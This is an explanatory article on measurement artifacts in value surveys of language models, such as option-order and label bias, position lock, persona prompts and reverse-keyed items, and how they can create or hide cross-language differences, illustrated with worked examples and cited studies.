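# Measurement artifacts in cross-lingual and survey-style value evaluations of language models

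## How a value survey is given to a language model

A value evaluation is a test that infers what a language model favours from its answers to questions with no correct answer, such as how much religion matters or whether work is a duty. Researchers usually borrow the questions from surveys written for people. They ask a model these questions, often in several languages, and compare its answers with those of human respondents, another model, or the same model in another language. Readers then see the result summarized in a short sentence, such as "the model is more religious in Arabic" or "the model has American values".

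A published claim about a model's values can be wrong even if every number behind it is right, because the model's answers can depend on an option's place in the list, a translator's choice of word, or an instruction to reply with one letter. An artifact is a feature of a result that comes from how researchers measured rather than from what they meant to measure. Artifacts can create an apparent difference between two languages or hide a real one. It is easiest to see where they arise by following a single question from the questionnaire to the published claim.

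### The questionnaires

The question "How important is religion in your life?" comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative national samples since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. In the master questionnaire for 2017 to 2021, religion is the last of six things that respondents rate as very important, rather important, not very important or not at all important. Interviewers must read every question exactly as written and in the printed order. They never offer "don't know" as an answer, but they record it if the respondent volunteers it. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks, and each translation goes through several rounds of validation before fieldwork begins.

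The World Values Survey has a European sister project, the European Values Study. According to the latter's *About EVS*, it also began in 1981, repeats its survey every nine years, and worked with the World Values Survey on the 2017 European interviews.

Two other instruments come from individual scholars. Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of research on work-related values, and its users convert the answers into country scores on several dimensions, such as individualism. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) is one of many studies that gave it to language models. In Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Value Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of a series of people and compare themselves with each one. When *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used the 21-item form, the prompt kept the original request to say "how much each person is or is not like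 you", even though the respondent was a language model.

Unlike the other surveys, which are academic, the Political Compass is a website. It places people on an economic left–right axis and a social authoritarian–libertarian axis according to their reactions to 62 propositions. It has no representative human sample, so a model's result shows where the model falls on the site's own axes, not how it compares with a population.

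### From the question to a number

The first decision is whether a question suits a model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) kept 101 World Values Survey questions and dropped those about the respondent's own health or life satisfaction. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) kept the item on what matters in life but changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. This rewording can change the answer, since a person with no use for religion may well think it very important in human life. The human respondents answered the original question.

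Next, researchers need the question in each prompt language, the language in which they put it to the model. Official translations exist for the big surveys, but not every study uses them. Libovický translated the English prompts into German and Czech with Google Translate, and native speakers then corrected the output against the official versions. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and asked native speakers among the authors to check the result.

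The researchers then put the question into a template, which usually lists the options with letters or numbers and ends with an instruction. Libovický's instruction is "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else." Wedgwood and colleagues tell the model to pick the closest option if it is not fully sure. Both are forced choice, meaning the model must pick one of the listed answers. Durmus and colleagues instead included "Don't know" as a lettered option. Neither approach matches a human interview, in which the person can decline to answer but is never invited to.

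A language model reads survey questions and writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then either always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). When sampling, a setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one, so a temperature below one makes the most probable token even more likely.

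First-token scoring skips the writing altogether. The researcher looks at the probabilities for the very next token and takes as the answer the option label with the highest one. Suppose the religion question gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.24, "C" 0.05 and "D" 0.01. The recorded answer is A, "very important". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, kept the whole distribution instead. They divided each label's probability by the total for all the labels, which here gives 50%, 40%, 8% and 2%. In either case the remaining 0.40 drops out of the record, although it belongs to tokens that might have opened a refusal or a longer reply. (The label that wins on probability is also not always the one the model goes on to write.)

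Studies differ in how they obtain a model's answers. Of the 25 studies Libovický tabulated, five read the probabilities, three used greedy decoding, seven drew a single sample per question, and one did not specify its method. In Libovický's tests, the average distance from human answers settled only after about 100 samples. For Llama 3, the mean squared difference from American respondents was about a third larger with greedy decoding, which always gives the same answer to the same question, than with sampling.

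Many survey items use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, typically from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which researchers code as 1 to 5. The religion item has four ordered answers, coded 1 to 4. Averaging the codes treats the gaps between adjacent answers as equal. When the average covers many questions, an increase on one can cancel a decrease on another.

The last step is to compare the model's answers with people's. The table shows how respondents answered the religion question in the United States (World Values Survey, 2024), Germany (World Values Survey, 2023) and Türkiye (World Values Survey, 2024). The shares are unweighted, and the averages leave out people who gave no answer.

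| | Very important (1) | Rather important (2) | Not very important (3) | Not at all important (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 19.9% | 2.30 |
| Germany, 2017–2018 | 13.9% | 24.6% | 35.2% | 25.9% | 2.73 |
| Türkiye, 2018 | 60% | 28.4% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.52 |

A model that answers "rather important" every time would average 2. That is 0.30 from the American average, 0.48 from the Turkish and 0.73 from the German, so the model appears closest to the United States. Santurkar and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On that measure the same model is closest to Türkiye, at 0.73 steps, followed by the United States at 0.96 and Germany at 1.01. The American average is near 2 because Americans' answers spread over the whole scale,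 and fewer than a quarter of Americans chose "rather important".

A deeper worry is whether the distributions can be compared at all. Most models in use have gone through instruction tuning, in which developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on requests paired with good replies, often also using people's ratings of its answers. Durmus and colleagues note that models tuned on human feedback tend to put most of their probability on a few options. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The human percentages measure how people divided over the question, while the model's percentage is the probability of a next token. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, point out that studies of this kind assume the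 two are comparable.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse when interpreting the results: that a model's answers change with the prompt language, that they change when the prompt names a country, and that the model resembles one culture by default.

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) report in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* that the same model can express different cultural values when a question is asked in Chinese instead of English. The cross-language shift is the change in a model's score when researchers give it the same questionnaire in another language. To show such a shift, researchers need a prompt that names no country and translations that preserve the questions' meaning. The shift must also exceed the noise floor, which is the variation produced by repeated runs and harmless rewording. Even a shift that meets these conditions doesn't show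 whether the model's Chinese answers resemble those of people in China.

A country persona is an instruction to answer as a person from a named country. To show its effect, a researcher holds the language fixed and adds or removes the instruction. The wording deserves care, because "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" are different requests. Wedgwood and colleagues tested all three and kept apart two things that are easy to merge: how far the answers moved, and whether they moved towards the human ones. They compute the second as

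directional alignment = d(baseline, human) − d(response, human)

where d is a distance between 0 and 1 and the baseline is the model's answer to the plain English question. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, changing only the language moved the answers by 0.137 on average and brought them no closer to the matching respondents (−0.005). The persona moved them by 0.193, with a gain of 0.031. Asking for a forecast of someone else's answer moved them by 0.261, with a gain of 0.073. Since the baseline is always English, the persona figure for Egypt also includes the switch to Arabic, so it does not isolate the persona.

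A persona prompt can also shift a model's answers in the right direction but too far. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians chose that answer, so on this option the model was further from Russian opinion with the persona than without it.

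The claim that a model has a default culture concerns prompts that name no country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) places five models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with the caveat that the result may depend on the English prompts and their phrasing. This caveat is serious because a default that appears only in English, or only in one answer format, is hard to call the model's default. Evidence for a default would have to come from several prompt languages and answer formats, with human data from many countries. It would also have to show that the model is close to its nearest country in absolute terms, because some country is always the nearest.

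Durmus and colleagues ran separate experiments on a model's default answers, its answers when the prompt named a country, and its answers to translated questions. By default, the answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country moved the answers closer to those of people in that country, but translating the questions did not make the answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. A study that changes language and country together cannot separate these effects. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) separates them by combining each of two prompt languages, English and Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona and no persona, which makes six conditions per model. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) also varied language and cultural perspective separately, across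 ten models and eleven languages, and found that naming a cultural perspective improved the match with human answers more than changing the language did.

### One set of answers or many

Two pictures of a multilingual model underlie the language question, which Labat and colleagues call the polyglot and the multitude. A polyglot expresses the same views in every language, while a multitude behaves like several monolingual models, each with its own views. In their example, a model behaves like a polyglot when it agrees in both English and German that protecting the environment is important. The same model behaves like a multitude when it agrees in English that work is a duty towards society but disagrees in German.

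Survey answers can distinguish the two pictures only if they are steady within each language. If the model is a polyglot, its answers should vary no more between languages than between harmless rewordings in one language. If it is a multitude, its answers should stay steady under rewording but differ between languages. When answers vary widely within every language, a gap between two languages' averages may be chance. A model may also fit one picture on some questions and the other on the rest, which is roughly what Labat and colleagues found in their experiment with the European Values Study.

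### How an artifact creates a difference, or hides one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers to the religion question would average 2.5 in both English and German if they depended only on what the options mean. In 40% of the German runs, though, the model returns whichever option is listed first. That option is "very important", coded 1, so the German average becomes 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9, and the researcher reports that the model is more religious in German by 0.6 of a step. This difference is larger than the real gap between American and German respondents and goes in the opposite direction. If the researcher reverses the list, so that "not at all important" comes first, the German average becomes 3.1 and the model looks less religious in German.

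Now suppose the difference is real. When the model answers by meaning, it averages 2 in English and 3 in German, but in half of the German runs it returns the first option, scored 1, regardless of meaning. The German average is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as the English average. The researcher wrongly concludes that the model is a polyglot, expressing the same values in both languages. This error is the harder one to catch, because people seldom look for an artifact behind a result of "no difference".

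### Stable answers to the wrong question

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with changes that should not affect it. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its user means to measure. A value evaluation needs both, but reliability is much easier to check.

A model can give repeatable survey answers that don't reflect its values. The crudest case is position lock, where a model picks the same answer letter, such as "B", whichever option it labels, so its score reflects a habit of choosing that letter. Greedy decoding can be misleading in a similar way, since an identical prompt should yield an identical answer each time, even if the model would answer differently when the question is reworded.

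Even if an answer stays the same after reordering and rewording, it may reflect something other than a value. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that all ten of their models gave fairly neutral responses on most topics. A model that consistently calls religion "rather important" might have learned a habit of giving mild answers to survey questions, and its answer might predict little about the advice it gives someone thinking of leaving a church. Researchers who survey people assume that what respondents say has some connection with what they do. Libovický notes that nothing guarantees this connection in a language model, and knows of no method that would establish whether it exists. Durmus and colleagues likewise warn that these surveys have limited validity for models, because nobody designed them for that purpose.

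Libovický found one way to examine this using only the questionnaire answers, by comparing the correlations between answers as well as their averages. Among people, for example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. One version of the Mistral model, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, came about as close to the American averages as some Western countries are to one another. But on Libovický's measure, its pattern of correlations was 1.62 from the American pattern, while the human populations in the study were between 0.64 and 0.95 from each other.

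## Balancing the order and labels of answer options

Option-order bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or number. On most questionnaires the second option is labeled B, so if a model chooses B too often, either bias may be the reason.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the effects of option order and labels using exam questions, where researchers can move the correct answer and see how the score changes. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On 1,000 questions with correct answers split equally among A, B, C and D, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, at 32.3%. To measure the imbalance, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions with the correct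 answer at A, B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. It is close to zero for a model with neither bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

They then shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. If the model had been favouring a position, the imbalance between letters should have largely disappeared, but it only fell to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out the whole option, the imbalance fell to 1.0. For this model, the letter mattered far more than the position, and label bias was also a main cause of the imbalance in most of the others. Option-order bias was less consistent. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still showed much of it without the letters. In Llama 2 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the benchmarks, possibly because the two biases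 had been partly cancelling each other.

### Base models after randomisation

Survey questions have no correct answer whose position can be varied, so the usual check is to reorder the options and see whether the model still chooses the same ones. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this check to 43 models, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The questions are factual, covering topics such as sex, health insurance and employment, but the answers came from the probabilities of the option letters, as in Santurkar and colleagues' study. The researchers presented each question's options first in the census order and then in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 (50 for OpenAI's models, to save money), and averaged the results.

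In the census order, the models differed widely. Small ones put nearly all their probability on A, whatever the question, and larger ones spread it more evenly. Averaging over orders almost eliminated the differences between base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Their answers were close to uniform on every question, at about 50% each for two options and 25% each for four. Most of the apparent variation between models therefore came from order and labels.

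After the same adjustment, instruction-tuned models' answers did vary from question to question, but they were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the American population's. GPT-4's answers resembled the census most, but were closer to it than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Looking for the population "closest" to a model is misleading when the model's answers are near-uniform, because they will always be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern again with the World Values Survey and Pew questions that Durmus and colleagues had used. On the religion question, for example, a model that gives each of the four answers 25% of the time averages 2.5, which is 0.20 from the American average, 0.23 from the German and 0.98 from the Turkish. The Wasserstein distance gives the same ranking, so the model appears most similar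 to Americans by either measure, even though its answers have nothing to do with religion.

They guessed that models favour the label "A" because it often opens an English sentence. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", another common opening word, and small models began to favour "I". With rarer openers such as R, S and N, label bias fell somewhat but option-order bias grew, so neutral labels don't solve the problem. If the guess is right, label bias should also depend on the prompt language, since "A" is a common word in English but not a word in German.

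### Reversed scales in the World Values Survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran the largest of these checks on actual value questions. They asked nine instruction-tuned models 62 World Values Survey questions in 167,400 simulated interviews, 300 for each model and question. The October 2025 version of the paper lists ten kinds of prompt change. An earlier version, which breaks the results down by model, lists eleven: reversing the options, dropping the refusal option, giving the scale an odd or even number of points, adding "This is very important to my research!", three sorts of typing error, synonyms, paraphrases, and a paraphrase combined with reversal.

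They had expected models to favour the first option but found the opposite in all nine. The first column of figures below gives the increase in how often a model chose the originally first option (such as "very important") when it was listed last. The second gives the share of questions for which reversing the options did not change the distribution of answers at all.

| Model | Rise when the first option moved to the end | Questions with unchanged answers |
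|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2,027.3% | 8% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | +188.9% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +118.2% | 50% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | +100.0% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +81.6% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +27.2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | +15.4% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +4.6% | 0% |

A rise of 2,027% means about 21 times as many choices, which is easy to reach from a small starting number. The smallest model had a rise of only 4.6% but was the least stable. Reversing the options changed all of its answer distributions, and typing errors changed nearly all of them. Reversal also changes an option's number along with its position, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the last position from a preference for the last number. It does show that the direction of the bias differs between setups, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a bias towards A.

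The other changes had more mixed effects. Larger models moved towards the middle of the scale when it had an explicit midpoint. Removing the refusal option hardly affected most models, but Qwen and Llama 8B drifted slightly towards the centre. The plea about important research left refusals unchanged or reduced them a little in the larger models, and increased them in Qwen and Yi. Longer scales made answers less stable for nearly every model. Combining a paraphrase with reversal reduced stability the most overall. Gemini's answers stayed the same on 53% of questions under paraphrase and 69% under reversal, but on only 24% under both. Tests that vary one thing at a time can therefore overestimate a model's stability.

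The order of answer options can change a model's answers much more than the nationality it is asked to play. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports answers on a scale from 0 to 1 from a model playing, among others, a German and an American. The averages were 0.48 for Germany and 0.47 for America with the original order of options, and 0.27 and 0.26 with the order reversed. Reversing the order moved the answers about twenty times as far as changing the country. A study that used one order for its German prompts and the other for its American prompts would have reported a large cultural gap.

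### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 depend less on order, at least in English and when they have a clear answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to recent models 33 times, 12 of them with the options swapped. The option listed first gained only 2.1 percentage points, and all 33 answers agreed in 82.7% of model-question pairs. The effects were larger in follow-up questions, mostly with GPT-5 mini, and their direction depended on the format. Answers shifted 15.8 points towards the first option when the model restated its view openly, and 23.3 points towards the last in a yes-or-no question.

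Smaller open models still show order effects on opinion questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in every model it tested on 134 four-option questions from American opinion polls. The effects were modest for Gemma 12B, whose Wasserstein distance from human answers varied from 0.267 to 0.285 as the option order changed.

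A model that shows little order bias on exams may still show it on a value survey. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests of four commercial models in which order bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models answered nearly every question correctly in any order, so any bias could not show up in the results. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues corrected for label bias, the answers that changed were mostly ones to which the model had given a low probability. On a value question, a model may not strongly favour any one answer.

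Low position bias in English is also only weak evidence of low bias in other languages. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 depended more on position in other languages than in English. A Qwen3 model had almost no position bias in English, but its performance fluctuated in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4 showed hardly any position bias. These tests have correct answers, so they don't measure how much a value score would change, but the results suggest checking order effects separately in each prompt language.

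### Ways to balance and what they cost

The complete remedy is to ask the question once with the options in every possible order and average the answers for each option. With k options there are k! orders, or 24 prompts for a four-point scale, 120 for a five-point scale and more than 3.6 million for a ten-point scale.

Cyclic rotation needs only k prompts for a question with k options. With four options, the first prompt lists them as 1, 2, 3, 4, the second as 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on, while the labels A to D stay in place. Each option therefore appears once in each position and under each label. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets of k orders with this property. Rotation reduces the problem but doesn't always eliminate it. According to *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), Zhang and colleagues combined rotation with a correction for favoured labels on two tasks with 20 options each. The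 share of answers that changed with the order fell from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18, but this took 20 times as much compute.

A researcher who already draws many samples per question can randomise the option order for each one without drawing more samples. The balance is then only approximate. In 40 samples with four options, a given option comes first about ten times, give or take three. *QSTN* (2025) describes a software tool that randomises or reverses the options automatically and can also change the label style.

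Rotating or shuffling the options on agreement and importance scales produces lists like "not very important, not at all important, very important, rather important", which no human respondent ever saw, so many researchers use only the normal and reversed orders. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the samples. *Stance Drift* (2026) kept the conventional order and repeated the analysis with the order reversed as a check, which moved its summary measure from 0.570 to 0.584. Two orders are enough if only the average matters. On a scale coded 1 to 4, the two codes at each position sum to five across the two orders, so answers chosen by position average 2.5, whichever position the model favours. Two orders are not enough for comparing distributions, because a model that tends to pick the first option will still give too many of both extreme answers.

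Zheng and colleagues also offer a cheaper correction, PriDe, for cases where the label probabilities are available. It assumes that

P(observed at a label) ∝ P(preference for the label) × P(preference for the option standing there)

A researcher can estimate a model's label preference by rotating the options on a small share of the questions so that each option appears under every label. Averaging the logarithms of each label's probabilities cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves the label preference. The researcher then divides the label probabilities on all the other questions by this preference and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of B, C and D, and that on some question the model gives A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. After the correction, A has 0.33 and B has 0.40, so the recorded answer changes from A to B. With four options,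 rotating 5% of the questions increases the number of queries by only 15%. But 5% of a 62-question survey is three questions, which is a small sample for the estimate, and a cross-lingual study would need a separate estimate for each language.

Zheng and colleagues advise against removing the labels, even though it worked well for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without labels, a researcher normally has to compare the probabilities of the full option texts, and accuracy usually falls. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on another benchmark. Removing labels would also add a new artifact to a multilingual survey, because the probability of a phrase depends on its length and how common it is, and both differ between "rather important" and its translations. Telling the model that the options are in random order did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo at all.

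Taking more samples in the same order can't replace balancing, since it only measures the biased answer more precisely. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 judged texts using six samples either way. It agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time when all six samples used one order, and 62.5% when three used each order. Their own benchmark gives 20 models two-option scenarios in a fixed order, at least 30 times each, at a temperature where repeated answers hardly vary. In 141 scenarios, a word-based check could tell which option expressed the value being counted, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that leans towards "Option 2" would therefore score higher on the value, and if it leaned that way only in Russian, the English–Russian comparison would show a cross-language shift. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the records don't include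 the effect's size or which models were tested. The researchers plan a balanced rerun.

### A difference that disappears, and one that doesn't

In an invented example that again uses the religion question, a model averages 2.0 in both English and Turkish when it answers by meaning. However, it picks the first option regardless of meaning in 20% of the English runs, and the last option in 20% of the Turkish runs. For any order of the options, its average in each language is then 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × the code of the option in the favoured position.

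| Order of the options | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The model seems more religious in English by 0.6 of a step when only the printed order is used, but more religious in Turkish when only the second order is used. The difference between the languages disappears over the full rotation.

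However, the balanced average is 2.1 rather than 2.0, because balancing spreads the stray answers evenly across the options and so pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The comparison between languages is not distorted as long as the share of stray answers is the same in both. If the share is 20% in English and 50% in Turkish, the balanced averages are 2.10 and 2.25, a gap of 0.15 even though the model's preference is identical in the two languages. No choice of orders will remove this gap. The researcher has to know how many answers follow the position or label of an option and how many follow its meaning.

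### When a locked answer looks neutral

Position lock, in which a model always returns the same letter, is the extreme case. When two options are shown in both orders, a locked model chooses each option exactly half the time, just as a model with evenly balanced views would. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tries to derive a model's values from its choices between pairs of outcomes, swaps the two outcomes and pools the counts, so a lock on a given pair would count as indifference between them.

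Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each setting one value against another, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. The researchers summarised how firmly a model takes sides with an extremity index:

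extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the share of draws in which the model chose one designated value. The extremity index is 1 if a model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. On one dilemma about fairness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places and chose the same value in 93% of draws. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 draws, so its P was exactly 0.5 and the dilemma added nothing to its extremity index.

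Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if the letter a model chooses in the majority of its answers is the same in both orders of the options. The three models with low extremity also had the most locked dilemmas. The researchers then asked these models the same questions again, first through the original test's client software, next directly through the developer's programming interface (API), and finally with reasoning enabled, so that the model could write out intermediate steps before answering.

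| | Client software | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: locked | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: locked | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash: extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash: locked | 100% | – | 22% |

The gaps are there because DeepSeek's model returns nothing through the API without reasoning. An auditor using the client software would have described the model as almost perfectly neutral, while one who enabled reasoning would have described it as fairly opinionated. For the two Claude models, most of the rise in extremity came with the move to the API, when reasoning was still off, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Another part may be the client's system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before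 a user's question. Adding a generic system prompt to the API changed P by an average of 0.170 for Opus and 0.126 for Sonnet, although it did not reproduce the client's results. It also stopped Opus from refusing to choose, which Opus had done in 85 of 720 draws.

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986, but Won and colleagues acknowledge that most of it is built in. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model's extremity can hardly exceed its share of unlocked dilemmas. With 11 of 18 dilemmas locked, Opus could not score much above 0.39, and it scored 0.34. Any set of models with different shares of locked dilemmas would produce a strong negative correlation. The main evidence is the repeated measurements in the table.

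Chance also produces apparent locks. An indifferent model that picks at random in every draw will have the same majority letter in both orders on 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that. Sonnet's 9 is not, and the researchers count it as undetermined. In a later test of four Claude models, they found three or four locked dilemmas per model and concluded that the lock persists. Random answers would give about six, so the count alone doesn't establish that.

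A lock need not hide an opinion, either. A model with no preference still has to return a letter, and always returning B is one way to do so. Won and colleagues claim only that a low extremity can't be interpreted until a lock has been ruled out, and they don't treat the reasoning-enabled scores as the models' true values. Their procedure for an audit has five steps:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
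2. For each question, note whether the majority letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked questions next to every extremity score.
4. Compare that share, with its margin of error, to the share expected by chance, and leave a low extremity uninterpreted until a lock is ruled out.
5. If many questions are locked, also report extremity for the rest.

The fifth figure tends to be high, because excluding the locked questions also removes many on which the model was evenly split. For Opus it was 0.62 on seven dilemmas. The procedure also requires recording the model's full reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly declined to choose, but the researchers' first program extracted a stray A or B from the refusals, which made the dilemma look locked.

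Comparisons of direction are more reliable than comparisons of strength. If two models fall clearly on opposite sides of a dilemma, neither can be fully locked on it, because a full lock would put P at 0.5. Grok 3 disagreed with five other models in this way, and these disagreements made up 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok 3 and each of them.

The blind spot remains with more than two options. Over four rotations, a model locked on a letter gives each answer 25% of the time, as does a model that spreads its probability evenly. The near-uniform base models of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues probably included both sorts, as the small ones had been answering A to nearly everything. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) offers a way to tell them apart without knowing the correct answers. Its flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the rotations.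 Its positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The product of the two is the overall imbalance between letters. A model locked on A for a quarter of the questions, and on B, C and D for a quarter each, has a flip rate of 100% but no skew, so it has no overall imbalance and would pass a check that each letter receives its fair share of answers.

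Individual answers can also change with option order while the average stays stable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options of a social-bias test, one of which was "unknown". A single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a substantive option solely because of position. This matters for studies that discuss individual questions, but hardly for those that report one overall score.

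Won and colleagues repeated their test in English with the eight models other than DeepSeek. P moved by 0.15 to 0.26 on average, depending on the model, and each model changed sides on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus's extremity rose from 0.66 in Korean to 0.82 in English. This rise may not reflect firmer views in English, because the prompt language may have changed how the model chose its letter. In a separate run with reasoning enabled, Opus used reasoning in 562 of 720 English draws but only 150 of 717 Korean ones. Comparing extremity between languages therefore requires the locked share for each language.

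## Using reversed questions to separate agreement from opinion

Directional response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, such as agreement, regardless of the question's content. Shuffling the options doesn't remove it, because a model with a habit of agreeing will pick "agree" wherever that option appears. If this bias is stronger in one prompt language than in another, the model's answers will differ between the two languages even when its opinions are the same in both.

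Survey researchers have long dealt with people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content by adding reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that disagreement expresses the value being measured. To measure traditional values, for example, a researcher might ask for reactions to both "Tradition matters more than individual autonomy" and "Individual autonomy matters more than tradition". Someone with traditional values agrees with the first statement, which is forward-keyed, and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both is mostly showing a habit of agreeing.

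### Calculating the trait and the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait θ is the respondent's actual position on what the items measure, which in a value survey is the opinion. The bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards agreement and negative if they lean towards disagreement. The noise ε averages out over many items.

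For forward items the two midpoints cancel, and the average answer is F = θ + b. For reverse-keyed items it is R = 2m − θ + b. The trait has opposite signs in the two averages and the bias has the same sign, so subtracting one average from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a set of such statements about tradition in English and German, where 5 means "strongly agree".

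| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Forward average (F) | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Reverse average (R) | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Estimated trait | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Estimated bias | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On the forward items alone, the model looks more traditional in English by 0.6. The reverse-keyed items are recoded as 6 minus the answer, so that a high score again means "traditional". On these items, the model scores 2.6 in English and 3.2 in German, so it looks more traditional in German by the same 0.6. The estimated trait is 3.4 in both languages, so the whole difference is due to bias.

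The calculation can also reveal a difference that forward items alone would miss. If the forward average is 4.0 in both languages but the reverse average is 2.0 in English and 3.6 in German, the estimated traits are 4.0 in English and 3.2 in German.

Averaging all the items together removes the bias only if half of them are reversed. Under the model above, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the recoded average is θ + (1 − 2p)b. With eight forward items and two reversed ones, 60% of the bias stays in the score, and the example would still show a gap of 0.36. Calculating F and R separately works with any mix, although an R based on only two items is imprecise.

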